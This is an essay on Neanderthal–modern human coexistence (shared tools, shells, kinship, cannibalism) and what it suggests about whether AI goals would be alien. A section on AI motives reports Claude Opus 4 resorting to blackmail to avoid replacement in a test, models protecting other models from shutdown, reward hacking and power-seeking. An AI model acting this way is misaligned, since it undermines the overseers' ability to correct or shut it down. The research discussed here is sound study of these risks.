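# Shared drives in Neanderthals and modern humans, and whether AI goals would be alien

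## What it would mean for humans and AI to share goals

People who study AI risk disagree about whether advanced AI systems will want the same sorts of things as humans, and about whether that would be good. Part of the debate draws on the prehistory of Neanderthals and modern humans. The two populations descended from a common ancestor, needed much the same food and shelter, and had children with each other, but the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago.

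### Neanderthals and modern humans

The Neanderthals, the population that disappeared, originated in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago, according to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025). The paper describes them as the predominant hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) of Europe and western Asia until modern humans arrived. Modern humans are our own species, *Homo sapiens*, including those alive 50,000 years ago. David Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, a preprint on Neanderthal origins, dates the split between the two lineages to between 825,000 and 694,000 years ago; other estimates are as late as 500,000. Modern humans left Africa for the Levant, the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, possibly more than 200,000 years ago, and met Neanderthals there and later across Eurasia.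 They had reached Europe by more than 45,000 years ago, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, and overlapped with Neanderthals there for at least 5,000 years. The last Neanderthals probably died between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago.

Researchers have not settled why Neanderthals died out. Amadei and colleagues sort the explanations into four families, which could all be true together: demographic problems (small, isolated groups with too few mates and too much inbreeding), environmental pressures (climate swings or new diseases), competition with modern humans for space and resources, and admixture, in which interbreeding absorbed the Neanderthals into the larger population. Motives matter a good deal to the competition explanation and hardly at all to some of the others. Amadei and colleagues also built a mathematical model that assumes the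 two populations are equally fit and the supply of immigrants is endless. In it, small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal communities, and over 10,000 to 30,000 years their genes replace almost all of the Neanderthal ones, without anyone having to want the Neanderthals gone. Because of its assumptions, the model shows only that this could have happened, but if something like it did, the Neanderthal case is weak evidence about anyone's goals.

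Writers on AI cite the case anyway because it is a rare example of two intelligent populations living side by side and one outlasting the other. A commenter in the forum discussion *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* calls our species "the last bipedal hominid standing" and says it out-competed or extinguished every other large-brained, highly social ape that evolved after the human and chimpanzee lines split about 7 million years ago. The commenter assumes that modern humans caused these extinctions, which hasn't been established. An analogy like this can show that an outcome is possible, but it gives little guidance on how likely it is.

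The comparison is also weakened by the fact that Neanderthals and modern humans were relatives. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that an early hominin could predict a rival by using its own brain as a template, because the two brains worked in nearly the same way. It could imagine having the other's preferences and knowledge and see what thoughts followed. They suggest that this ability also led people to share each other's feelings, so that they wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this account as a guess and admit that the real story is more complicated. An AI, they argue, has no human-like brain to reuse and must learn a model of people from scratch.

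This difference could make AI either more or less of a threat to humans. Perhaps the Neanderthals disappeared despite kinship and a capacity for sympathy on both sides, in which case a newcomer with neither would be more dangerous. Or perhaps kinship was the problem, because common ancestry led both populations to want the same game and valleys, neither of which a data centre needs.

### Goals, needs and bonds

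Which reading is better depends on what the two kinds of agent have in common. "Shared goals" can refer to at least three things: final goals, needs and social bonds. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Needs are the resources an agent must have to live or operate, whatever its final goals are. Social bonds are ties of kinship, mating, friendship or exchange that make one agent's welfare matter to another.

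Suppose two families share a well that yields forty buckets a day in a dry summer, and each family needs thirty. Both want their children to grow up healthy. They quarrel because they need the same water, and having very similar final goals doesn't help, because each family's goal concerns its *own* children. Now suppose a daughter of one family marries into the other and has a baby. The well still yields forty buckets, but each family now has someone in the other household for whom it would go thirsty, which gives them a reason to settle the quarrel.

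Having similar goals is different from having the same goal. Two families who each want their own child to live can be enemies, but if both want one particular child to live, they will pool their water. People who say that human-like AI would share our goals can mean either, but only goals directed at the same outcome lead to cooperation by themselves.

Strange goals need not bring conflict. A third family that cared nothing for children and lived only to paint could be a good neighbour if it drank from its own spring. If it needed the well to mix its pigments, it would compete with everyone else for the water. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with other goals, and some instrumental goals help with nearly everything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists self-preservation, resources, information and cognitive enhancement, and calls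 the pursuit of them power-seeking. Agents with no final goals in common may therefore still compete for the same things, though how much they do depends on their goals. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that only cares about delivering coffee within five minutes, which gains nothing from a takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will) that would take longer than that.

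A commenter on the same essay observes that almost nobody on Earth fully shares their values, partly because everyone cares specially about themselves, yet the rest of the world has not violently tried to disempower the commenter. So agents with different final goals can live in peace, and mostly do. But people who live this way are roughly equal in strength and have laws and trade between them, and it is an open question whether either condition would hold between humans and much more capable machines.

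Neanderthals and modern humans shared many needs. Both were large-bodied hunter-gatherers on one continent, so they had a lot of what ecologists call niche overlap, meaning they depended on many of the same resources. They also had some bonds, since they had children together. AI systems need electricity, land and hardware, which overlap more narrowly with human needs, and it is much less clear whether they could have anything like a bond.

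### Four positions on AI motives

Four positions recur in the debate.

- Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce alien motivation, meaning motives with no close human counterpart, and they expect a future steered by such motives to contain nothing that people value.
- The computer scientist Stuart Russell, interviewed by CNN (2023), expected something closer to home: the people who wrote the training text had purposes, so a system trained to imitate them will naturally end up with similar ones.
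- Others hold that AI will be safer than any living rival because natural selection never gave it hunger, fear of death or an urge to dominate.
- Others again think that human-like motivation is itself the danger, since people deceive, cling to life and seize power, and a machine could learn all of that from them.

Whether AI motives will resemble human ones is a separate question from whether the resemblance would be good. In a written statement for the US Senate, Russell expected imitation to give language models human-like objectives and added that "we cannot determine what those are". Yudkowsky and Soares grant in *If AIs are trained on human data* that human text makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they think this "doesn't help much" because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* raises a milder worry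 about alien motives, that the stranger a motive is, the harder it is for humans to predict what it will lead to in a new case. The essay treats this difficulty as a different concern from the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### How developers build a language model

Much of the disagreement is about what training does to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers build it in stages.

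In pretraining, developers give a model the opening of a document, such as a novel, news story or web forum, and adjust its parameters to make the real continuation more probable. They repeat this over a very large body of mostly human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this teaches more than grammar. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to represent what each of them wants. The characters a model learns to simulate in this way, which the paper calls personas, can come from real people, fictional characters or fictional robots.

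After pretraining, a model will already act as a crude assistant if someone formats its input as a conversation between a user and a helpful "Assistant" and lets it write the Assistant's lines. It is still only predicting text. In post-training, developers use many such conversations to adjust its parameters further, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and bad ones less likely.

Post-training draws on two methods. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce answers that people have given. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Formally, training pushes the model toward behaviour that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards,

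$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Behind an imitated answer stands a person who gave it. Behind a reinforced answer there is only the score, and a model can sometimes get a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

So human-like motives, if a model has any, most plausibly come from pretraining and imitation, while reinforcement learning leaves the most room for motives that no human ever had. Researchers disagree about whether imitation is harmless. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists both imitation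 learning and reinforcement learning as ways AI agents could acquire values at odds with ours. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion covers only systems trained to imitate, and developers now use a good deal of other training as well.

### Inferring motives

All four positions involve claims about motives, which nobody can observe directly. The evidence is bones, tools and DNA for Neanderthals, and mostly behaviour for AI.

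Bones and tools can show what happened to a body or what somebody made, but the interpreter has to supply the reasons. Scientists and novelists long drew from this evidence a story in which clever, well-armed modern men invaded Europe, raped Neanderthal women and slaughtered the rest. The historian Peter Sahlins calls this a familiar colonial fable in *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror* (Popular Archaeology). In *When Neanderthals and Modern Humans Coexisted*, Zwart, Peeters and colleagues (2026) find a related bias in the research itself. Until recently, researchers tended to ask what decisive difference set modern humans apart, and this question shaped both the scientific debates and the novels. Researchers who look for such a difference in sparse remains have a fair chance of finding one.

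The first Neanderthal genomes, published in 2010, showed that Neanderthals and modern humans had interbred. DNA can show that mating took place and roughly when, but not whether affection, exchange between groups or capture led to it. In a preprint, Reich asks why Neanderthals carried Y chromosomes (which pass from father to son) and mitochondrial DNA (which passes from mother to child) from the modern human line, although about 95% of their ancestry was archaic. He considers the data compatible with an expanding group in which the men stayed put and local women joined them, and also with one in which the women stayed and local men joined. The genomes therefore don't settle which sex joined the other's group, let alone why.

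With AI, the evidence is plentiful, but a single behaviour can still fit several motives. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model in a fictional scenario, the model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic now thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Ars Technica, 2026, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*), though this is the company's diagnosis of its own product. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives two other reasons an AI might try to preserve itself. Staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, and well-meaning people might give an AI a wish to survive because they want a more human-like companion. The blackmail supports the fear of human-like motives if the model learned it from stories. If the model instead worked out that it could achieve nothing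 once switched off, its behaviour counts against the hope that machines without evolved drives will be harmless.

Researchers at the University of California faced the same ambiguity when they found AI models acting to keep other AI models from being shut down. According to Fortune (2026), the team's possible explanations included patterns copied from human protectiveness, a general aversion to harming other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity".

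Asking the model about its goals is not much better. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and let the model finish it. The model filled in making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway AI's goal. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. More likely, the model was completing a familiar kind of story.

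Unlike archaeologists studying Neanderthals, researchers studying a language model can change its internal workings. Marks and colleagues describe experiments on internal patterns that are active when a model processes text about secretive or sarcastic people. When researchers artificially strengthened those patterns, the assistant itself became secretive or sarcastic. This is good evidence that the assistant's manner draws on what the model learned about human characters, but weaker evidence about what, if anything, the assistant wants.

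## Two caves in the Levant: shared tools, prey and ornaments

Some of the most direct evidence of how alike Neanderthals and modern humans were comes from Üçağızlı II, a cave on Türkiye's Mediterranean coast, just north of the Syrian border. The cave is at the northern end of the Levant, on a route that people leaving Africa could have followed into Eurasia. Baykara, Turan and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* that Neanderthals lived there from about 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and modern humans from about 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. Apart from their own remains, the two populations left behind much the same things.

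### Who lived in Üçağızlı II

Human remains are scarce in the cave. The excavators found four loose teeth and part of a jawbone with two more teeth in it, according to Hunt's CNN report, *Prehistoric cave discoveries hint at shared culture between Neanderthals and humans*. Teeth are useful here because their shape differs reliably between the two species. The team X-rayed the internal structure and identified three modern humans and two Neanderthals, one of them a child of about eight whose jaw still held teeth that had not come through. These details come from JST's *ネアンデルタール人と現生人類は価値観を共有していた* (2026), a release from the team's Japanese institutions and funder. Its title means "Neanderthals and modern humans shared values", a bolder claim than the journal paper's abstract makes.

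The team dated the layers with optically stimulated luminescence, which estimates when buried mineral grains were last exposed to sunlight. The results were similar to those in an earlier Turkish paper on the 2021 season, *Orta Paleolitik Dönem İnsanlarının Akdeniz Kıyı Şeridine Adaptasyonu* (Baykara, Eren-Kural and colleagues, 2023), which used uranium in the cave's mineral crusts to date the whole deposit to between about 75,000 and 42,000 years ago.

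As far as anyone can tell, the two species occupied the cave one after the other. The team never found both in the same layer, according to ScienceAlert, and Baykara told CNN that "we cannot yet prove direct contact". The sample is also small, with only five individuals for 30,000 years. The excavators infer which species lived in the cave, and when, from a handful of teeth, so if a band of Neanderthals camped there 55,000 years ago and left no teeth, they would be mistaken for modern humans.

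The soil is also thin. JST's *Evidence suggests cultural exchange between Neanderthals and humans* (2026) puts the dated strata at 30 centimetres thick, while according to the Japanese release the team has dug down about 70. Either way, one centimetre of soil covers at least four centuries, and a small shell that slipped down slightly could pass from one species' record into the other's. Some mixing has certainly happened near the top. In 2023 Baykara and colleagues described squares where animals, kept in the cave by herders, had churned surface soil into the upper layer, and a spot that somebody had probably filled with earth from an illegal dig. The excavators record the position of each find to the millimetre, which should help them spot displaced objects, but mixed layers would also look like a continuous culture.

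### Tools, prey and shells

The team has recovered 19,252 stone artefacts. Both species made flint tools in a style called Mousterian. In the upper layer, which the 2023 paper covers, toolmakers relied mainly on the Levallois method, shaping a block of flint so that one blow would take off a flake of the form they wanted. Of the 244 finished tools, 23% were scrapers, the most common type among those the team could classify, and another 10% were pointed Mousterian pieces.

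Both species also got their flint from the same places. The 2023 paper traces the upper layer's flint to its sources by the rind left on 310 pieces. About 65% came from river pebbles, which people probably collected on ground that now lies under the sea. Another 22% has the soft white rind of flint from limestone some 35 kilometres away, and the remaining 13.5% matches a source about 15 kilometres away. So people sometimes passed over the nearer flint, or visited the farther source for other reasons. These percentages come from a single layer, so we can't use them to tell whether one species travelled more than the other.

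Wild goat, fallow deer, roe deer and wild boar were the main prey throughout, according to Live Science's *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago*. Hunters of both species also carried the same parts of the carcass back to the cave. The 2021 season produced 8,228 pieces of animal bone, mostly splinters that the team could identify only as coming from a medium-sized hoofed animal. The rest included 284 pieces from fallow deer, 133 from goat, 131 from roe deer and 52 from boar. Over 90% of the bone came from the long bones of the legs, and some had cut marks and burns. People also ate shellfish, leaving 570 shells in that layer, mostly limpets and sea snails.

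The inedible shells are a more surprising similarity than the tools and prey, since both populations hunted on the same coast. Excavators have found 59 of these shells, and 29 belong to a small sea snail, *Columbella rustica*, which archaeologists had previously linked only with modern humans. It turned up in both the Neanderthal and the modern human layers and was the most common inedible shell in every period, although the beach had plenty of other kinds. Six have holes and may have been beads. One from the Neanderthal occupation shows signs of deliberate heating, which changed its colour, and another is smooth from either polishing or long wear, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Our Ancestors Loved Shell Trinkets, Just Like Neanderthals*. Baykara and colleagues cautiously call the shells "manuports", meaning objects that somebody carried in from elsewhere. There isn't enough evidence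 to call most of the 29 jewellery.

### Tinshemet Cave

A similar claim about a much earlier time comes from Tinshemet Cave in central Israel. Yossi Zaidner of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues published their finds in 2025. The main finds, according to Live Science's *Neanderthals, modern humans and a mysterious human lineage mingled in caves*, are five burials, Levallois tools, and the bones of large game such as wild cattle, horses, deer and gazelles. The sediments and one of the skulls date to about 110,000 years ago. The dead lay in a fetal position, often with ochre, a red mineral pigment. EarthSky (2025) adds that the stone tools and animal bones in the pits suggest a ritual, but that it is too early to call the cave a burial ground.

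Nobody yet knows who these five people were. They might have been early modern humans, the children of mixed groups, or members of a third population. A skull from Nesher Ramla, ten kilometres away, may belong to a distinct kind of human that lived in the area from about 420,000 to 120,000 years ago, according to SAPIENS's *Who Is the Nesher Ramla Homo?*

Zaidner bases his argument on a comparison of Tinshemet with Skhul and Qafzeh, two other Israeli caves of the same period. The skeletons from the three caves differ considerably in anatomy, but the tools and burials are very similar. He concludes that different kinds of human had "very substantial contacts" and adopted each other's habits, and he suspects that some of the dead were hybrids. Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London, who did not take part in the work, thinks that the burials at all three caves belong to *Homo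 sapiens* alone, and that Neanderthals were responsible for the different behaviour at later sites such as Kebara and Amud. He grants that interbreeding could explain some of the anatomical variety. Tel Aviv University's *Earliest Evidence of Neanderthal–Homo sapiens Interbreeding Found in Israel* describes a child from Skhul with traits of both species.

If Stringer is right, Tinshemet is a case of one species behaving consistently and has no bearing on what Neanderthals and modern humans had in common. Üçağızlı II is better evidence because its excavators know which species their fossils belong to, though they have only a few.

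### Why the remains look alike

The simplest explanation is that both populations lived in the same surroundings. Goats, deer and boar were the available prey on the coast, and two kinds of large-bodied hunter would probably have come to eat them independently. Evidence from Spain gives this some support. Beech, in *Cavemen gathered shellfish using same methods as modern humans, suggests study*, reports that Neanderthals there were collecting shellfish 115,000 years ago, mostly in the colder months, much as modern humans later did. They are unlikely to have learned this from modern humans, who settled in western Europe tens of thousands of years later.

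The surroundings explain the shared tools less well, because two populations can live in the same place and still work flint differently. Neanderthals and modern humans also lived at different times at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, but their tools differed sharply. The modern humans at Mandrin made much finer pieces, perhaps for bows and arrows, around the time that modern humans at Üçağızlı II were making the same Mousterian tools as the Neanderthals before them.

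Mandrin also counts against common inheritance as the explanation. Both species could have inherited the dexterity to shape flint, and perhaps a general liking for small, pretty objects, from their common ancestors. But everyone in both species would share an inheritance that old, so it should have made them alike in France too. A preference for one kind of snail seems even less likely to have lasted that long. Inheritance probably explains why both species were able to live this way, but not why they used these particular tools and shells.

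The remaining explanation is contact, which the excavators favour. Toolmakers worked flint from particular places by a particular method, and collectors chose one kind of shell from many natural objects, so it is very unlikely, according to JST's Japanese release, that each species developed the whole combination independently. This argument is reasonable but weaker for the shells, because *Columbella rustica* is a common ornament at ancient sites around the Mediterranean and is among the oldest ornaments known. If many groups liked it, it is less of a coincidence that two groups at one cave did. Newcomers could also have picked up some habits without meeting anyone, by finding old flakes and shells on the cave floor.

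The contact may also have happened much earlier and somewhere else. The team cannot tell whether its modern humans belonged to the big migration out of Africa about 60,000 years ago or descended from people who had reached the Levant about 100,000 years ago and stayed. If they descended from the earlier group, they could have grown up in a regional tradition that their ancestors already shared with Neanderthals, perhaps the one that Zaidner sees at Tinshemet. Ludovic Slimak, who led the excavations at Mandrin, told CNN he was most interested that modern humans at Üçağızlı II appear to belong to "a deeply local, well-rooted Mousterian tradition". A 2017 paper, *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, had already described the two species' material cultures in the Levant just before the replacement as "indistinguishable".

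The environment seems enough to explain the diet, while contact at some point looks like the best explanation of the toolmaking. Contact is still a hypothesis. The team did no genetic analysis, and the published abstract limits its conclusions to this place and period.

### Needs, tastes and what followed

The evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans shared needs is strong. Tens of thousands of objects indicate that they ate the same animals, worked the same flint and sheltered in the same chamber. The evidence doesn't depend on whether the two species ever met. Their niches on this coast overlapped about as much as archaeology could detect.

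Evidence about final goals is much thinner. Naoki Morimoto of Kyoto University, one of the study's lead researchers, reasons that food was a matter of life and death for these people, and they valued inedible shells anyway, so art and curiosity must be basic human desires. In Kyoto University's *A common culture of cave dwellers*, he says that the two groups were "probably sharing symbolic preferences". They may have been, but inedible shells can still be useful. People give ornaments as presents, wear them to show which group they belong to, and use them to impress a possible mate, and someone who collected shells for any of these purposes wanted them as a means to something else. The sample is also small. A dig of some 20 square metres found 29 shells from a span of 30,000 years, about one for every thousand years, and a single necklace could account for several of them.

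Even if the two groups did have the same taste, it would be the weaker kind of shared goal, like that of the two families who each want their own child to thrive, because two people who love the same shell may trade it or fight over it. Morimoto's hopeful hypothesis is that recognising their own taste in strangers who looked so different helped lead to the interbreeding that ancient DNA has revealed. He also suggests that the Neanderthals of this coast would have found it easier to get on with nearby modern humans than with Neanderthals in Europe. Nothing found in the cave so far can test either idea.

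After the time of Tinshemet, modern human fossils almost vanish from the Levant for some 40,000 years while Neanderthal fossils appear. Most researchers think modern humans withdrew and Neanderthals took their place, though Morimoto's team thinks some modern humans may have stayed. After 59,000 years ago the replacement went the other way. Modern humans moved into Üçağızlı II, and the Neanderthals later died out everywhere. Anyone who treats the Neanderthals as a precedent for what happens between two intelligent populations with the same needs should count both outcomes, since the same overlap seems to have preceded each.

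April Nowell, an archaeologist at the University of Victoria who was not part of the study, told Live Science that two kinds of human cannot occupy one ecological niche indefinitely. Competition for the same goats and deer may therefore explain why only one kind survived, but something else must explain why it was modern humans. Some researchers think Neanderthals were less flexible thinkers with a more limited capacity for language, but others dispute this. Nowell suspects that the fossil record may not yet have revealed the differences that mattered. The layers at Üçağızlı II don't show whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals out of the cave or found it empty.

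## Neanderthal families: kinship, care and violence

Tools and shells can show that two populations lived alike, but they can't show whom anyone cared about. DNA, which can identify relatives, and the skeletons of badly injured people are better evidence of that. Neanderthals had close families and kept some severely disabled people alive. At one Belgian cave, somebody, probably other Neanderthals, also butchered and ate women and at least one child from another region.

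### How DNA identifies relatives

Everyone carries two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent. To compare two bones, geneticists read one copy at random from each bone at many places where individuals vary. They count how often the two readings differ and divide by the typical figure for unrelated individuals. The expected result is

$$p_0 = 1 - \frac{r}{2},$$

where $r$ is the fraction of their DNA that the two share through recent ancestors. Unrelated individuals score 1. A parent and child share half their DNA and score 0.75, as do full siblings, while a grandparent and grandchild score 0.875. Two bones from the same person score 0.5 rather than 0, because half the time the random reading picks up the person's other copy.

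Geneticists can also look for signs of which sex moved between groups by comparing mitochondrial DNA, inherited from mothers, with Y chromosomes, inherited from fathers. If men stay in the band where they were born and women move in from elsewhere (patrilocality), the men descend from a few forefathers and have nearly identical Y chromosomes, while the women bring in varied mitochondrial DNA. If the men move instead, the pattern reverses.

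### Chagyrskaya Cave

The most detailed picture of a Neanderthal community comes from Chagyrskaya Cave in southern Siberia, at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' known range. Neanderthals probably used the cave as a short-term hunting camp between 59,000 and 51,000 years ago. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* (Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2022) reports DNA from 11 individuals there and two more at nearby Okladnikov Cave.

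A man and a teenage girl from Chagyrskaya scored 0.77, so they were either parent and child or brother and sister. Siblings share the same mitochondrial DNA, as do a mother and son, but these two had different types, so they were father and daughter. The father also had the same mixture of two versions of mitochondrial DNA as another man. Such mixtures usually vanish within three generations, so the two men were probably close relatives through their mothers and may have shared a grandmother. A boy and a woman were second-degree relatives, perhaps nephew and aunt. These matches show that at least some of the 11 lived at the same time, which is rarely certain for people found in one cave.

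Skov and colleagues estimated the size of the community from inbreeding. A child whose parents share recent ancestors inherits some long, identical stretches of DNA from both parents. All eight individuals with good enough DNA had such stretches, covering between 1.6% and 14.9% of the genome. One mating between close relatives could explain them in a single family, but finding them in everyone tested suggests that the whole community was small. The levels resemble those of mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20.

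The Y chromosomes were far more alike than the mitochondrial DNA. On average, two men's Y chromosomes traced back to a common ancestor about 450 years earlier, compared with about 4,350 years for mitochondrial DNA. Skov and colleagues simulated many kinds of community to see which would produce this difference. The best match was a community of 20 in which 60% to 100% of the women had come from another group.

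Y chromosomes would also be alike if a few men fathered most of the children. That explanation fit only slightly worse (7.4 against 6.2, where lower is better), which is not enough to reject it. The better reason to doubt it is that it requires a community of about 300, while other estimates for Neanderthals range from 3 to 60. Some women must also have stayed, or the two men would not have shared that rare maternal mixture.

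As with interbreeding, the DNA doesn't tell us why the women moved. Bickle, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Moving to Stay in (a Woman's) Place*, complain that patrilocality has become the standard reading of such data for later European prehistory, often with no discussion of what it involved. Nor should one cave stand for all Neanderthals. Anthropologist John Hawks argues that their societies must have varied a good deal over such distances and up to 200,000 years. (Hawks, in *Matrilineal networks may be the key to understanding Neanderthal mixture*, is mainly concerned with evidence that Neanderthal men and modern human women had children together more often than the reverse.)

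Movement between bands also had limits. The Chagyrskaya Neanderthals shared some mitochondrial lineages with their neighbours at Okladnikov, but they apparently had no similar ties with the Denisovans, an extinct related population that lived about 100 kilometres away at Denisova Cave at around the same time. The two populations could have children together, since a much earlier girl from Denisova Cave had a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father. Yet Skov and colleagues found no sign that the Chagyrskaya Neanderthals had gained any Denisovan DNA in the previous 20,000 years.

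### El Sidrón

The case for patrilocality began with El Sidrón, a cave system in northern Spain that held the remains of at least 12 Neanderthals who died about 49,000 years ago. *Genetic evidence for patrilocal mating behavior among Neandertal groups* (Lalueza-Fox, Rosas and colleagues, 2010) found only three types of mitochondrial DNA among them. Seven individuals had type A, one had type B and four had type C. The three adult men all had type A, while the three adult women each had a different type. The researchers concluded that this was a family group in which related men had stayed together and women had joined them.

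Critics reasonably called the evidence inconclusive. Four of the six adults had type A, so even if type were unrelated to sex, all three men would have it one time in five. The sexing is also less certain for the women than for the men, because the team identified women partly by not finding a Y chromosome, which can also happen when the test fails. Lalueza Fox, Rosas González and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Vigilant and Langergraber*, maintained that patrilocality was "still the most plausible explanation". It may well be, especially given the later findings from Chagyrskaya, but six adults were too few to establish it.

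It isn't certain that the 12 lived together. Their bones had fallen into the gallery from a higher level when the ground collapsed. Lalueza-Fox and colleagues say they can't be sure that everyone died at the same time, but many of the stone flakes found with the bones fit back together, which suggests one short episode. Later work supports the idea that they were a family. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* lists 17 congenital anomalies among the 13 individuals identified by then, and at least four people had clefts in the first neck vertebra. Shared defects like these are common among close relatives.

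### Sunghir and the wider network

Sikora, Seguin-Orlando, Sousa and colleagues (2017), in *Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers*, sequenced the genomes of four modern humans buried close together at Sunghir in western Russia about 34,000 years ago. The four came from a small population, as the Chagyrskaya Neanderthals did, but they weren't very closely related and showed no more inbreeding than living hunter-gatherers do. The team suggests that small bands belonged to a larger network in which people found partners.

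People in both places lived in small groups and took partners from outside, but the modern humans seem to have had many more outsiders to choose from. Marta Mirazón Lahr of Cambridge, quoted by ZME Science, credits "sophisticated cultural systems" with holding the Sunghir network together. In *Prehistoric humans are likely to have formed mating networks* (2017), a Cambridge press release, Eske Willerslev, another member of the team, says there is nothing like Sunghir's ornaments among Neanderthals. Neanderthals did have ornaments, but none as lavish.

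The comparison is only suggestive, because the people at Sunghir lived thousands of years after the last Neanderthals and Chagyrskaya was a remote outpost. Skov and colleagues note that Neanderthals at Vindija, in Croatia, probably had a larger population. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* describes the same contrast between inbred, isolated Neanderthals and better-connected modern humans, but calls it inconclusive. If the contrast is real, the two species may have felt much the same about their relatives but differed in how many strangers they could turn to for help in a bad year.

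### Care for the disabled

Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man who lived about 50,000 years ago in what is now Iraq, died at 40 to 50 years old. A blow had crushed his left eye socket, he had lost his right forearm and hand, and he walked abnormally. Trinkaus and Villotte (2017), in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, report that bony growths had also blocked his ear canals, leaving him effectively deaf in his right ear and probably hard of hearing in his left. They argue that he could not have survived among large predators without help.

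Comparisons with apes weaken some of this evidence for care. Wild apes manage with one eye, and apes that lose a hand in a snare still climb and feed. Trinkaus and Villotte accept that several Neanderthals once cited as proof of care could have coped alone. They argue that Shanidar 1 needed others because of his combination of impairments, especially his deafness, since a man who can't hear a predator needs companions who can. This is a good argument that he lived in a group, but it is less clear how much his companions did for him, because they could have kept him safe simply by letting him stay.

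A child from Cova Negra in eastern Spain is more telling, because a young child can do little in return for help. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez et al., 2024) describes a fragment of the child's skull containing the inner ear. The malformations would have caused severe hearing loss and attacks of disabling vertigo, and Down syndrome was the only condition the team considered that could account for all of them. The child lived to at least six. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* reports a search of 9,855 ancient genomes, in which none of the children with Down syndrome had lived beyond 16 months.

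Conde-Valverde and colleagues doubt that the mother could have managed alone for so long, and take the child as support for the view that Neanderthals helped each other out of compassion rather than in expectation of a return. The child's survival is strong evidence of years of care, but it doesn't settle the motive. The mother could have repaid her helpers even if her child could not, and in a band the size of Chagyrskaya's many of the helpers would have been relatives, so concern for kin is enough to explain the care. It is also not certain that the child was a Neanderthal. The fossil came from a disturbed, undated layer that held some later material, and the team assigned it to Neanderthals from the shape of the inner ear, with a probability of 94%.

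### The victims at Goyet

Several late Neanderthal genomes come from Goyet, a cave in Belgium's Meuse Basin. The 101 Neanderthal bones and teeth found there are about 41,000 to 45,000 years old, and nearly a third have marks of human handling. People had cut off the flesh, broken the long bones for marrow and used some fragments to sharpen stone tools. They treated horse and reindeer carcasses the same way.

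Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe*, identified at least six individuals: four women or adolescent girls, a child and a newborn boy. The newborn's one surviving bone has no cut marks. The four women were not close relatives, and sulphur in their bones, which reflects where their food came from, suggests they grew up or lived in one region some way from the cave. Cosnefroy and colleagues conclude that a hostile group singled out small, slight women, and perhaps their children, from one or more neighbouring groups. They suggest the aim may have been to reduce a rival group's ability to reproduce.

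Selection by the attackers is the most likely explanation for the mixture of victims at Goyet, though the odds against chance are less extreme than they first appear. The team drew six individuals at random from model populations and matched the Goyet mixture in under 2% of draws. But any exact mixture is fairly rare. The mixture at El Sidrón, which the team does not consider selective, came up in only about 3% to 7%. More simply, four adults chosen without regard to sex would all be women one time in sixteen. The women's small size adds little to the case for selection, since Neanderthal women were generally smaller than men, and the four were about as tall as the two presumed females in the comparison sample. Women who had recently joined the local men would also look foreign and unrelated. The team acknowledges that Neanderthal women moved between groups, but thinks the absence of men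 needs another explanation.

The killers' identity is also uncertain. *Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* notes that the cave contains the victims but not the people who ate them. Cosnefroy and colleagues think other Neanderthals are the more likely killers, partly because nobody has found evidence that modern humans of that period used human bone to sharpen tools. They can't rule out modern humans, who were living 600 kilometres away in Germany at about the same time.

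The motive is even harder to establish. Butchery marks show that people processed the bodies as food, but an earlier study of the site, *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe*, could not determine whether they were also performing a ritual. The plentiful horse and reindeer bones are evidence against starvation. The human bones fall well short of showing that the killers meant to stop a rival group from having children, since men who wanted captives, or who found women easier to catch, could have left the same remains.

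### Kin and outsiders

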